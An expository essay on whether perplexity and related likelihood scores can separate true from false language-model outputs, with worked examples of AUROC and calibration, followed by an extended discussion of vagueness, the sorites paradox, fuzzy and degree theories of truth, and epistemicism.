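# Degrees of truth in sentences, and whether fluency measures can tell true model outputs from false ones

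## Sentences, truth values and how a language model scores text

A sentence is fluent if it reads naturally to a competent speaker, and true if its claim matches the facts. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is both. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has the same grammar and number of words and reads just as well, but it is false. Someone who knew English but no geography couldn't tell which sentence was true.

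Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce both true and false sentences. They assign probabilities to possible next words, and anyone who can see those probabilities can compute how expected a finished sentence was. Engineers have long used the result as a measure of fluency. It would be convenient if the same number also helped to tell true outputs from false ones, since computing it takes very little computing power and no reference book. Whether it can help depends partly on how the models work and partly on the nature of truth, because the number varies by degree and philosophers disagree about whether truth does.

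### What is true or false

Strictly speaking, many sentences have no truth value (they are neither true nor false) until someone uses them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* entry gives an example. Smith, in London, looks out of the window and believes that it is raining. Ramirez, in Madrid, wakes up, remembers yesterday's weather report and believes that it is raining, then looks out and sees sunshine. The two would use the same words, yet Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they cannot believe the same thing. Philosophers call the thing believed a proposition, or more plainly a claim, and treat propositions as what is primarily true or false. Calling a sentence true is shorthand for saying that the claim it makes in its context is true. We often need this shorthand for model outputs, because a one-word answer such as "Canberra" can be true or false depending on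 the question.

Bivalence is the principle that every meaningful statement is either true or false. The logician Gottlob Frege built it into his system, whose only truth values are the True and the False. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* entry describes how Jan Łukasiewicz proposed as early as 1918 to take further values seriously. He had in mind statements about an open future, such as "There will be a sea battle tomorrow", and he read his third value as "possible". Once a logician gives up bivalence, there is no obvious reason to stop at three values, and later systems have many. Vague words such as "tall" and "heap" are another reason to allow more than two.

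Being true is different from being truthful. A statement is truthful when the speaker believes it, and beliefs can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives two examples. If George sincerely announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and it has none, his statement is truthful but false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner who believes his comrade is with cousins tries to mislead his guards by telling them that the comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner's statement is untruthful but true.

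Writers on AI use the "truthfulness" of a sentence to mean just its truth, whatever the speaker or model believed or intended. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, report that the word is used for saying only what corresponds to the facts, and they separate it from honesty because a person can make an honest mistake. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, write about the truthfulness of statements, and each statement in their data is labelled "true" or "false" according to whether it is factually correct.

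### From next-word probabilities to perplexity

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence about Walden Pond that breaks off after "so beautifully". "Blue", "green" and "clear" are likely continuations, and "refrigerator" is not. The chapter is mainly about older, simpler models that use only the previous few words, but the arithmetic is the same for current models.

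The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability. Multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

This product is the sequence likelihood. When the text is an answer, each factor also depends on the question that came before it.

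Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead. The negative logarithm of one token's probability is its surprisal:

$$s_k = -\log_2 P(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A certain token has a surprisal of 0 bits, a token with probability one half has 1 bit, and a token with probability one quarter has 2. Perplexity takes the average surprisal per token and undoes the logarithm:

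$$\text{PPL} = 2^{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k} = P(w_1, \dots, w_n)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The sequence likelihood is ½ × ¼ × ½ × ¼ = 1/64. The surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, for a total of 6 bits, or 1.5 bits per token. The perplexity is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83. Most papers use natural logarithms and powers of *e*, which changes the average surprisal to about 1.04 but leaves the perplexity the same.

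*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a perplexity of *k* means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among *k* equally likely options. In the example, that is a little under three options per token. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language that has only the words "red", "blue" and "green". If a model gives each word a probability of one third, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of exactly 3. If another model gives "red" 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each, the same text has a perplexity of 1.89. Perplexity therefore depends on the model as well as the text.

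Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear in the text, as *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) points out. Token entropy uses the whole spread of probabilities at a position:

$$H_k = -\sum_{v} p_k(v)\,\log_2 p_k(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is the average surprisal of all the tokens that might come next, each weighted by its probability. The two measures can part company. Let a model give one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each. The entropy is about 0.24 bits, which is very low. If the text nonetheless continues with one of the three unlikely tokens, that token's surprisal is 6.6 bits. Nor is high entropy always a bad sign. After "My favourite colour is", a good model should spread its probability widely.

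### Why likelihood serves as a measure of fluency

Ungrammatical and garbled strings are rare in training text, so models give them low probability. Spelling correctors have long used this to choose "There are two midterms" over "Their are two midterms". In *LogitScope*, Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026) ran the 320-token preamble of the US Declaration of Independence through a small language model, first as written and then with the words in reverse order. Perplexity rose from 11.75 to 1,833.76, and the average probability per token fell from 0.55 to 0.09. The words were the same both times, so the difference comes from their order. The size of the gap probably exaggerates how well the method works, because reversal destroys both grammar and sense, and a passage this famous is almost certainly in the model's training data, which would lower the first perplexity figure.

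Raw sequence likelihood is a flawed fluency measure because it falls with length. Every extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1. Four tokens with probability 0.5 each give a likelihood of 1/16, and eight such tokens give 1/256, although every token is equally expected. Length normalisation removes this effect by averaging over tokens, as in perplexity (2 for both texts) and mean log probability (the logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of tokens). *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) also uses a weaker correction, a penalised version that divides the log probability by ((5 + length)/6) to the power 0.8. Going from 10 tokens to 20 then raises the divisor by about half instead of doubling it.

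Rare words cause a second distortion. "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu" are equally fluent, but a model has seen "France" far more often and will usually give the first sentence the higher score. The pair comes from Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, who tested a correction called SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio). It subtracts the log probability that the same tokens would have with no context at all, and only then divides by length:

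$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\ln P_{\text{model}}(S) - \ln P_{\text{no context}}(S)}{|S|}$$

The experiment by Kann and colleagues is dated, because its language models were small recurrent networks trained on news text, but it is a clear early check of likelihood against human judgment. It used 2,955 sentences and short passages that four automatic systems had shortened. Three to five people had rated each output from 1 (disfluent) to 3 (fluent). Kann and colleagues measured how closely each score followed the ratings, using a correlation coefficient on which 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. With a word-based model, perplexity reached 0.325, mean log probability 0.403 and SLOR 0.454. SLOR did slightly better, without any human-written versions, than the best of the traditional methods, which compare an output with several such versions and reached 0.429 at most.

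Perplexity and mean log probability rank any set of sentences in the same order, because one is a fixed function of the other. The gap between 0.325 and 0.403 reflects only the shape of the scale, since perplexity exaggerates the differences between the worst-scoring sentences. The human ratings were also noisy, with agreement between raters at only 0.337 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which limits how well any score could do. Even people do not always separate fluency from content. In some extreme cases, one rater gave an output the top mark for fluency and the lowest for content, while another did the reverse.

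Research on a related question, how acceptable speakers find a sentence, supports the same conclusion. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between speakers' judgements and the best recurrent network's SLOR scores, and finds that the penalised log probability suits later models better. These correlations are moderate, so likelihood is reasonable to use as a fluency measure across many sentences, but it leaves a lot of room for error about any single one.

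### Hallucination, AUROC and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" when someone asks for the country's capital. Some older work uses the word more broadly, for text that is nonsensical or departs from a source document. A hallucination need not be a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in models, distinguishes the two because a lie requires stating something one knows or believes to be false.

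Perplexity can be used to detect hallucinations by treating a higher value as a higher risk. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that compares detection methods, includes this as a baseline, computing the perplexity of the response from the model's own token probabilities. Researchers mostly judge such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the score ranks a random false output as more suspect than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two false outputs have perplexities of 9 and 4, and three true outputs have perplexities of 2, 3 and 6. The false output has the higher perplexity in five of the six possible false-true pairs (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

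The same measure can be applied to any two classes, including grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, though likelihood separates these less well than one might expect. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. Length normalisation helped somewhat, but no version of the score exceeded 0.75 on this measure. Yet the same models gave the higher probability to the grammatical member of a closely matched pair about 80% of the time. Matched sentences share most of their words and their subject, so the effects of these on probability largely cancel, which does not happen in a mixed pool of sentences.

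AUROC concerns order only. Calibration concerns the numbers themselves: a score is calibrated when claims that receive 0.7 are true 70% of the time. If ten answers receive 0.7 and seven are true, the score is calibrated on them; if only four are true, it is off by 0.3. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort *n* answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

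$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A score can rank every true answer above every false one and still be badly calibrated. If five true answers get a confidence of 0.99 and five false ones get 0.95, the AUROC is 1. But if all ten fall into one bin, the average confidence is 0.97 and only half the answers are true, so the calibration error is 0.47. Conversely, when half the answers are true, a score that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank them.

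Perplexity can rank true answers above false ones better than chance and still be badly calibrated. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested confidence scores on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. For the model Qwen3-8B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.744, well above guessing, and a calibration error of 0.848, not far from the worst possible. (The AUROC counts refusals to answer as zero confidence, and the calibration error leaves them out.) The questions are so hard that the commercial model gpt-5-mini was right only about 20% of the time, so an error this large means near-certain scores on answers that were mostly wrong. Someone who has checked a sample of answers by hand can correct much of this error by replacing each score with the share of checked answers near that score that were true. This doesn't change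 the AUROC as long as the answers stay in the same order.

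## Vague sentences and theories on which truth comes in degrees

"Canberra is the capital of Australia" is plainly true, but "Canberra is a big city" is harder to judge. Nearly half a million people live there, and someone who knew the exact figure and had settled which cities to compare it with could still be unsure whether to agree. Under bivalence, the sentence must still be either true or false. Some logicians and philosophers prefer to say that such a sentence has a degree of truth between 0 (wholly false) and 1 (wholly true).

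The trouble comes from the word "big", which is vague, meaning that no sharp boundary separates the things it applies to from the rest. *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (Smith, 2008) contrasts "heavy", which is vague, with "weighs over 20 kilograms", which isn't. Vague words have borderline cases, to which they neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) gives the example of Gloria, whose height we may know precisely without being sure whether she counts as tall.

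### The sorites paradox

Vagueness leads to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* entry reasons that one grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap doesn't make it one, so no number of added grains will produce a heap.

Tallness gives a version that is easier to count through. Line up 101 men, numbered 0 to 100. Man 0 is 200 cm tall, each man after him is half a centimetre shorter than the last, and man 100 is 150 cm. The argument has 101 premises:

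- Man 0 is tall.
- If man 0 is tall, then man 1 is tall.
- If man 1 is tall, then man 2 is tall.
- And so on, down to: if man 99 is tall, then man 100 is tall.

The argument needs only one rule of inference, modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", infer "B"). The first two premises give "man 1 is tall", the next gives "man 2 is tall", and after 100 applications we reach "man 100 is tall", which is false.

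The argument must go wrong somewhere, but each part looks fine. Hardly anyone disputes that a man of 200 cm is tall, and modus ponens is among the most secure rules of inference. Yet if one of the conditionals is simply false, some man in the line is tall while his neighbour, half a centimetre shorter, is not. Epistemicists accept this and hold that we cannot know where the boundary falls. Supervaluationists accept that there is such a pair but say that no particular pair is truly described as the one. Degree theorists say that the conditionals are very nearly true, and that their small shortfalls from full truth add up.

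### The case for degrees

The best argument for degrees of truth comes from gradual change. If truth has only two values, then in a line of men ordered from tallest to shortest, "he is tall" has to switch from true to false between two men who look the same height. Smith calls this the jolt problem. Adding a third value seems to replace the one drop with two smaller ones. Smith bases his own definition of vagueness on a principle he calls Closeness: if two things are very similar in the respects that matter to a predicate, then sentences applying it to them are very similar in how true they are.

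Fermüller (2010), reviewing *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, compares Closeness with the better-known principle of Tolerance, on which the two sentences would be identical in respect of truth. Tolerance makes the sorites paradox unanswerable, because a chain of 100 identities makes the sentences about man 0 and man 100 identical in respect of truth too. Closeness allows a tiny difference at each step. Smith thinks the paradox convinces us because accepting Closeness often leads us to act as if we believed Tolerance.

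Closeness makes sense only if two sentences can be nearly equal in truth without being equal, so a defender of bivalence will object that Smith has assumed his conclusion. Fermüller replies that the definition is the core of a theory, and that the theory should be judged as a whole against its rivals. That seems fair, but it means Closeness is not independent evidence for degrees of truth.

Another common but weaker argument is that "Ann is taller than Bea" means that "Ann is tall" is truer than "Bea is tall". However, the comparison is between heights. If Ann is 195 cm and Bea is 190 cm, both are clearly tall, and both sentences seem fully true. Fermüller reports that linguists who study vagueness generally keep truth conditions bivalent and rely on context instead. On one common analysis, "tall" means having a height above a threshold set by the context. Comparatives give stronger support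 for degrees of truth in borderline cases. If two men are both borderline tall, the taller is the better candidate for the word "tall", and a theory with a single middle value has no obvious way to represent that difference.

### How degrees combine

A theory of degrees needs rules for compound sentences. Łukasiewicz began with three truth values and later allowed every number from 0 to 1. He and Alfred Tarski published an axiom system for the resulting logic in 1930. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry traces modern fuzzy logic to Lotfi Zadeh, who in 1965 introduced fuzzy sets, which can have members to a degree. If Gloria belongs to the set of tall people to degree 0.6, then "Gloria is tall" is true to degree 0.6. These logics are truth-functional, meaning that the degree of truth of a compound sentence depends only on the degrees of its parts.

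The table gives Łukasiewicz's functions, where *a* and *b* are the degrees of truth of A and B, and the value of each function when *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4.

| Sentence | Degree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − *a* | 0.2 |
| A and B (weak) | min(*a*, *b*) | 0.4 |
| A and B (strong) | max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | 0.2 |
| A or B (weak) | max(*a*, *b*) | 0.8 |
| A or B (strong) | min(1, *a* + *b*) | 1 |
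| if A then B | min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*) | 0.6 |

Weak "and" is as true as its less true part. Strong "and" adds the parts' shortfalls from complete truth. A is 0.2 short and B is 0.6 short, so their strong conjunction is 0.8 short. The conditional "if A, then B" is completely true when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, it falls short of complete truth by the difference between them. All of these agree with the ordinary truth tables when *a* and *b* are 0 or 1.

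"Fuzzy logic" is a family of logics, and others in the family use different functions. Zadeh's minimum, maximum and 1 − *a* are the most familiar. Gödel logic also uses the minimum for "and", but its conditional takes the value *b* whenever B is less true than A, which gives 0.4 in the example. Product logic multiplies for "and" (0.32) and divides for "if" (0.5).

In 1974, Robin Giles defended Łukasiewicz's choices with a betting game. Each simple sentence is paired with an experiment whose result can vary between trials, and a player who asserts the sentence pays the opponent $1 if the experiment fails. If the sentence's degree of truth is 0.8, the chance of failure is 20%, so asserting it costs 20 cents on average. A player who asserts "if A then B" agrees to assert B if the opponent asserts A. In the table, A has degree 0.8 and B has degree 0.4, so the opponent can expect to pay 20 cents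 for A and the player 60 cents for B. The player's expected net loss is therefore 40 cents, which corresponds to the conditional's degree of truth, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If B were truer than A, the opponent would do better not to assert A, and the player would lose nothing. The game shows that the functions form a coherent system, but it doesn't specify what experiment could be paired with "man 40 is tall".

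### A sorites of 100 steps

Suppose that tallness decreases evenly along the line of men, so that "man *k* is tall" has degree 1 − *k*/100. (It would be more realistic to give the first few men 1 and the last few 0, but this makes the arithmetic easier.) Man 0 gets 1, man 1 gets 0.99 and man 100 gets 0. The consequent of each conditional has a degree 0.01 lower than the antecedent, so by Łukasiewicz's rule the conditional has degree 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

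Now apply modus ponens, requiring only that the conclusion be at least as true as the strong conjunction of the premises. "Man 0 is tall" (1) and the first conditional (0.99) guarantee "man 1 is tall" to degree 0.99. The next step guarantees 0.99 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.98. After 50 steps the guarantee is down to 0.5, and after 100 steps it is

$$\max(0,\; 1 - 100 \times 0.01) = 0.$$

The conclusion can therefore be wholly false, and it is, even though every premise is at least 0.99 true and no single step goes wrong. A universal statement takes the lowest degree of truth among its instances, so "each man in the line is tall if the man before him is" also gets 0.99. This fits people's reactions to the paradox, since they find this premise very hard to deny but won't accept the conclusion.

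The result depends on the choice of functions. Joseph Goguen, who applied fuzzy sets to the sorites in *The Logic of Inexact Concepts* (1969), used multiplication. Multiplying the degrees of 100 conditionals, each 0.99 true, gives about 0.37, so the conclusion could not be wholly false. A longer line of men would bring the product closer to 0, but the product reaches 0 only if one of the conditionals is wholly false. With Gödel's conditional, the diagnosis fails because "if man 50 is tall, then man 51 is tall" would be true only to degree 0.49, and nobody finds it that doubtful.

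The diagnosis of the sorites also depends on the definition of validity. In most fuzzy logics, an argument is valid if wholly true premises always lead to a wholly true conclusion. By this standard modus ponens is valid, and the sorites is a valid argument whose premises are not quite true. Kenton Machina, in *Truth, Belief, and Vagueness* (1976), considered a stricter standard, on which the conclusion may never be less true than the least true premise. Modus ponens is then invalid, because "man 50 is tall" (0.5) and the next conditional (0.99) lead to "man 51 is tall" (0.49). Under either standard the degree theorist can say where the paradox goes wrong, but not everyone will accept that modus ponens is invalid.

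### Red and not red

If "it is red" has degree 0.5 for a tomato halfway between orange and red, then "it is not red" also has degree 0.5. By the minimum rule, "it is red and it is not red" has degree 0.5 too. Many philosophers think that a contradiction should always be wholly false. Timothy Williamson made the point with the example of a man waking up, for whom "he is awake and he is not awake" would have to be half true at some moment. Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, traces the objection from Kit Fine and Hans Kamp in the 1970s through five decades of restatements, and complains that it persists despite repeated rebuttals.

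One reply is to use Łukasiewicz's strong "and", which gives "it is red and it is not red" a degree of 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. But this also gives 0 to "it is red and it is red", which ought to be no less true than "it is red". Because "it is red" and "it is not red" have the same degree here, a degree theorist can make both conjunctions 0 or both 0.5, but can give them different degrees only by giving up truth-functionality.

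Dorothy Edgington gave it up. Her degrees, which she calls verities, measure closeness to clear truth and combine in the way probabilities do:

$$v(A \text{ and } B) = v(A) \times v(B \text{ given } A)$$

Here *v*(B given A) is the verity B would have if we decided to count A as true. If we count the tomato as red, "it is not red" gets 0 and "it is red" gets 1, so the contradiction gets 0.5 × 0 = 0 and "red and red" gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Verities are not probabilities in the usual sense, because someone who knew everything about the tomato's colour would still give "it is red" a verity of 0.5.

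| Sentence | Minimum and maximum | Strong "and" and "or" | Verities |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and red | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| red and not red | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| red or not red | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Edgington had a second objection to the minimum rule. Someone wants a ball that is small and red. One ball is clearly red and borderline small, and another is borderline on both counts. The first is surely the better match, yet the rule makes "it is small and red" true to degree 0.5 for both balls.

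Verities also handle the sorites, without changing classical logic. If we read "if man *k* is tall, so is the next" as "it is not the case that man *k* is tall and the next man isn't", each such premise has verity 0.99 in the even line. Edgington showed that in a classically valid argument the conclusion's shortfall from 1 cannot exceed the sum of the premises' shortfalls. Here that sum is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so again the conclusion may be wholly false. However, "some man in the line is tall and the next man isn't" gets verity 1, although the verity for each particular pair is only 0.01. Anyone who turned to degrees to avoid a sharp boundary may find this hard to accept.

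Another reply is to deny that borderline contradictions sound wholly false. David Ripley (2011) showed people a circle and a square at various distances and asked how strongly they agreed that the circle "is near the square and isn't near the square". Agreement was highest for the middle distances, where it averaged about the midpoint of the scale. Sam Alxatib and Jeffry Pelletier (2011) showed people a drawing of five men of different heights, and nearly half accepted that the man of middle height was "tall and not tall".

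These results make the value of 0.5 seem less absurd, but they don't show that people have half-truth in mind. In Alxatib and Pelletier's data, more people accepted "tall and not tall" of this man than accepted plain "not tall". That counts against the minimum rule, which never makes a conjunction truer than one of its parts. Another explanation is that speakers use vague words both loosely and strictly. Paul Égré's *Half-Truths and the Liar*, a chapter in a 2021 collection edited by Nicolai and Stern, illustrates this with a 185 cm standard for "tall", where nobody can reliably detect differences of under 2 cm. Anyone above 183 cm is then loosely tall, but only those above 187 cm are strictly tall. A man of 185 cm is both loosely tall and loosely not tall, so a speaker who agrees to both need not be thinking of degrees.

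### False precision and fuzzy plurivaluationism

We understand perfectly well what it means to call Peter a rather nice guy, but as Fermüller says, it is virtually impossible to defend the view that this means he is nice to degree 0.873. Nothing in the way people use "nice" seems able to make 0.873 right and 0.874 wrong, though the mathematics of the real numbers is not at fault. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) records that Susan Haack made this complaint in 1979, in what may be the first use of the phrase "artificial precision" against fuzzy logic.

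A related worry is that degrees of truth bring back sharp boundaries. If "he is tall" has an exact degree of truth for every man in the line, there is a first man for whom it is less than wholly true, and that boundary seems as arbitrary as one between the tall and the not tall. Borderline cases also seem to have borderline cases of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of twilight, which is the borderline between day and night but has no clear beginning.

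Smith's answer is a theory called fuzzy plurivaluationism. It starts from ordinary fuzzy logic, in which an interpretation of the language fixes how far each predicate applies to each thing, and so gives every sentence a degree of truth. Smith then denies that there is one correct interpretation. The ways people use "nice" rule out many interpretations, such as any that makes a cruel man nicer than a kind one, but many others remain, and nothing selects one of these as what we really mean. So there is no single correct degree to which Peter is nice. If three of the acceptable interpretations give him 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, we can say only what they have in common.

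The interpretations may have a good deal in common. If "Paul is nice" is true to degrees 0.5, 0.65 and 0.7 on the same three interpretations, then Peter is nicer than Paul on each, and we can say so without qualification. If "this soup is hot" is true to degree 0.75 on all three, it is truer than "Peter is nice" on one interpretation and less true on the others, so the question of which is truer has no answer. This seems right, and it answers another old objection to fuzzy logic, that assigning numbers to sentences forces them all into a single order.

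Smith splits the problem of higher-order vagueness into the jolt problem and the problem of locating the boundary. The first goes away because degrees change gradually on each interpretation, and the second because the interpretations put the boundary in different places. But if the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable interpretations is exact, the false precision has only moved up a level. Fermüller separately questions whether the theory can explain differences in meaning such as that between "definitely very tall" and "very definitely tall".

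Critics also object that fuzzy logic abandons classical logic, since "red or not red" can be only half true. Smith recovers the classical rules by redefining a valid argument as one whose conclusion has a degree of truth of *at least* 0.5 whenever every premise has a degree *above* 0.5. For sentences built with "not", weak "and" and weak "or", this definition gives exactly the classically valid arguments.

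To prove this, suppose that on some fuzzy interpretation the premises are all above 0.5 and the conclusion is below it. We round every simple sentence above 0.5 up to 1 and every one below 0.5 down to 0, and round those at exactly 0.5 either way. Because the values of compounds are computed with 1 − *a*, minimum and maximum, every compound above 0.5 also becomes 1 and every compound below 0.5 becomes 0. The rounded values are therefore an ordinary true-false assignment with true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is not classically valid. Conversely, any classical counterexample is already a fuzzy one that uses only 0 and 1. "Red or not red" can never fall below 0.5, so it counts as a logical truth, and "red and not red" can never rise above 0.5.

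Fermüller thinks Smith gives up rather a lot. The conclusion of a valid argument no longer has to meet the standard the premises met, and the match with classical logic fails once we add Łukasiewicz's conditional. If A is 0.6 true and B is 0.3 true, then "if A then B" is 0.7 true, so both premises of modus ponens are above 0.5 but the conclusion is below it. To keep the match, "if A then B" has to mean "not A or B". But then the premises of the sorites are no longer all 0.99 true. For example, "If man 50 is tall, then man 51 is tall" is only 0.5 true, the larger of 0.5 and 0.49. So the diagnosis of the 100-step argument and the recovery of classical logic require different conditionals. Smith has to rely on Closeness, and our habit of acting as if Tolerance were true, to explain why we find the premises plausible.

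The proof also suggests that most of the degrees are unnecessary, because validity depends only on whether a sentence's degree of truth is above, at or below 0.5. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022) argue that three values are enough for both Smith's account of consequence and the jolt problem. On their approach, if one man is strictly tall, then a man whose height we can't tell apart from his is at least loosely tall, so no single step in the line goes from strictly tall to not even loosely tall. If they are right, Smith's main aims give no reason to want a continuum of degrees. A continuum would still let us rank borderline cases against each other.

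### Is "true" itself a matter of degree?

People call statements "half true", "very true" and "not completely true", and sometimes say that one thing is truer than another. If we take these phrases at face value, ordinary speakers seem to treat truth as a matter of degree, which makes it less likely that logicians invented the idea.

Linguists sort adjectives by the modifiers they accept. "Prime" has no scale, so a number can't be partly prime. "Tall" has a scale with no top, so "completely tall" sounds wrong. "Full" has a scale with a top, so a glass can be completely full. Égré argues that "true" belongs with "full", since a claim can be completely true, partly true or true to some extent. The philosopher Peter Unger classed it the same way in the 1970s.

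Haack had rejected this view in 1980. She argued that "extremely flat" is fine but "extremely true" is not, and that "very flat" suggests less than perfectly flat, while "very true" needn't suggest less than perfectly true. Égré answers that "extremely" is a poor test because it also goes with words like "tall" that have no maximum, and that the suggestion carried by "very" is easy to cancel in both cases. He also considers whether "more true" might be like "very pregnant", which stretches a yes-or-no word to mean "far along in the pregnancy". But people ordinarily say "partly true" and not "partly pregnant". On balance the evidence favours Égré, though he admits that the line between words with no scale and words like "full" is thin.

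It is less clear what the scale measures. In one of Égré's examples, a seller described a closet organiser as 27 inches high, and a customer review called this "technically" true but almost false because the measurement left out the attachments at the top. The description is simply true if the height excludes the attachments and simply false if it includes them. Following David Lewis, Égré suggests that one sentence is "more true" than another if it is true on every precise reading on which the other is true, and on some others as well. Such degrees are compatible with a sentence being either true or false on each precise reading, so they don't establish that a sentence with one fixed meaning can be 0.6 true.

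Égré also holds that "true" has a strict sense (wholly true) and a loose one (not wholly false), much as "opaque" can describe a glass that lets through no light or one that merely isn't clear. Mankowitz (2024), in *One "True" Meaning*, reviews the standard tests for words with several meanings and finds no good evidence that "true" is one of them. "That is a bank, but it isn't a bank" is consistent if the first "bank" means a lender and the second a riverside, but "'Chaplin is funny' is true, but it is also not true" still sounds contradictory. She also finds no good evidence that the meaning of "true" shifts with context, as that of "tall" does. Her tests count against "true" having two senses, but not against it having a scale, and she grants that they can miss senses that are very close.

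Even if "true" is gradable, degrees are hard to fit into most existing theories of truth, as Mankowitz noted in the abstract for her talk *True Gradability* (2021). Many philosophers hold that "'Bo is tall' is true" amounts to no more than "Bo is tall". Suppose that "Bo is tall" has degree 0.5. If "true" means wholly true, then "'Bo is tall' is true" has degree 0, so the two sentences are not equivalent. If "'Bo is tall' is true" instead has the same degree as "Bo is tall", both have degree 0.5 and remain equivalent. Égré's formal theory takes the second approach and treats strict and loose truth as different thresholds on the same scale.

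## Accounts of vagueness without degrees of truth

Epistemicism and supervaluationism, the main rivals of degree theories, both keep classical logic. They therefore accept that somewhere in the line of 101 men, a tall man stands next to one who isn't tall.

### Epistemicism

Suppose man 43, who is 178.5 cm, is the last tall man in the line. Then "if man 43 is tall, then man 44 is tall" is false, and the other 99 conditionals are true. The sorites has one false premise, and bivalence still holds. Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of the view that there is a sharp boundary like this but we cannot know where it is.

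Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, sets out Williamson's main argument for bivalence. It relies on the principle that "man 50 is tall" is true if and only if man 50 is tall. If the sentence is neither true nor false, then it isn't true, so man 50 is not tall. But its negation isn't true either, so man 50 is not not tall, which is a contradiction. Wright replies that anyone who believes in truth-value gaps should accept the principle only in a weak form, on which whenever one side is true, so is the other. If "man 50 is tall" has no truth value, then "'man 50 is tall' is true" is false. The two sides can therefore differ in truth value, so we can't infer "not tall" from "not true".

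Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, gave an argument about two clones who grow at exactly the same rate. If clone A starts growing a moment before clone B, it seems A must become tall first. So at some moment A is tall and B isn't, though their heights differ by as little as we like. Wright answers that an earlier start guarantees an earlier finish only when the finish is at least as sharply defined as the start, and "is tall" is much vaguer than "has grown taller".

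If these replies work, the main attraction of epistemicism is that it keeps classical logic unchanged. It still has to explain why nobody can find the boundary. Williamson's explanation, set out in the handbook chapter *Vagueness*, starts from the idea that knowledge can't depend on luck. A belief counts as knowledge only if it would also have been true in every slightly different situation where the person formed it in the same way. This leaves a margin for error around everything we know. Williamson adds that the boundary of "tall" depends on how people use the word, so slightly different habits of speech would have moved it slightly. This second idea is known as semantic plasticity, and Domosławski (2022), in a thesis on the subject, calls it the central component of epistemicism.

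Someone who believes that man 43 is tall has a true belief. But if speakers had used "tall" slightly more strictly, it would have applied only up to man 42, and the same words would have expressed a falsehood. The believer is right by luck and so doesn't know that man 43 is tall. Measuring him wouldn't help, because his height was never in doubt.

Wright complains that margins for error explain too little. They explain why nobody can know that man 43 is tall and man 44 isn't, but not why nobody can know that the boundary does *not* fall between men 41 and 42. Semantic plasticity seems to explain this, since a small change in usage could have put the boundary there. Magidor and Kearns, in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, raise a more basic problem. They describe beliefs that fail Williamson's requirement but, they argue, still count as knowledge. If they are right,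 there could still be a sharp boundary, but our ignorance of it would need another explanation.

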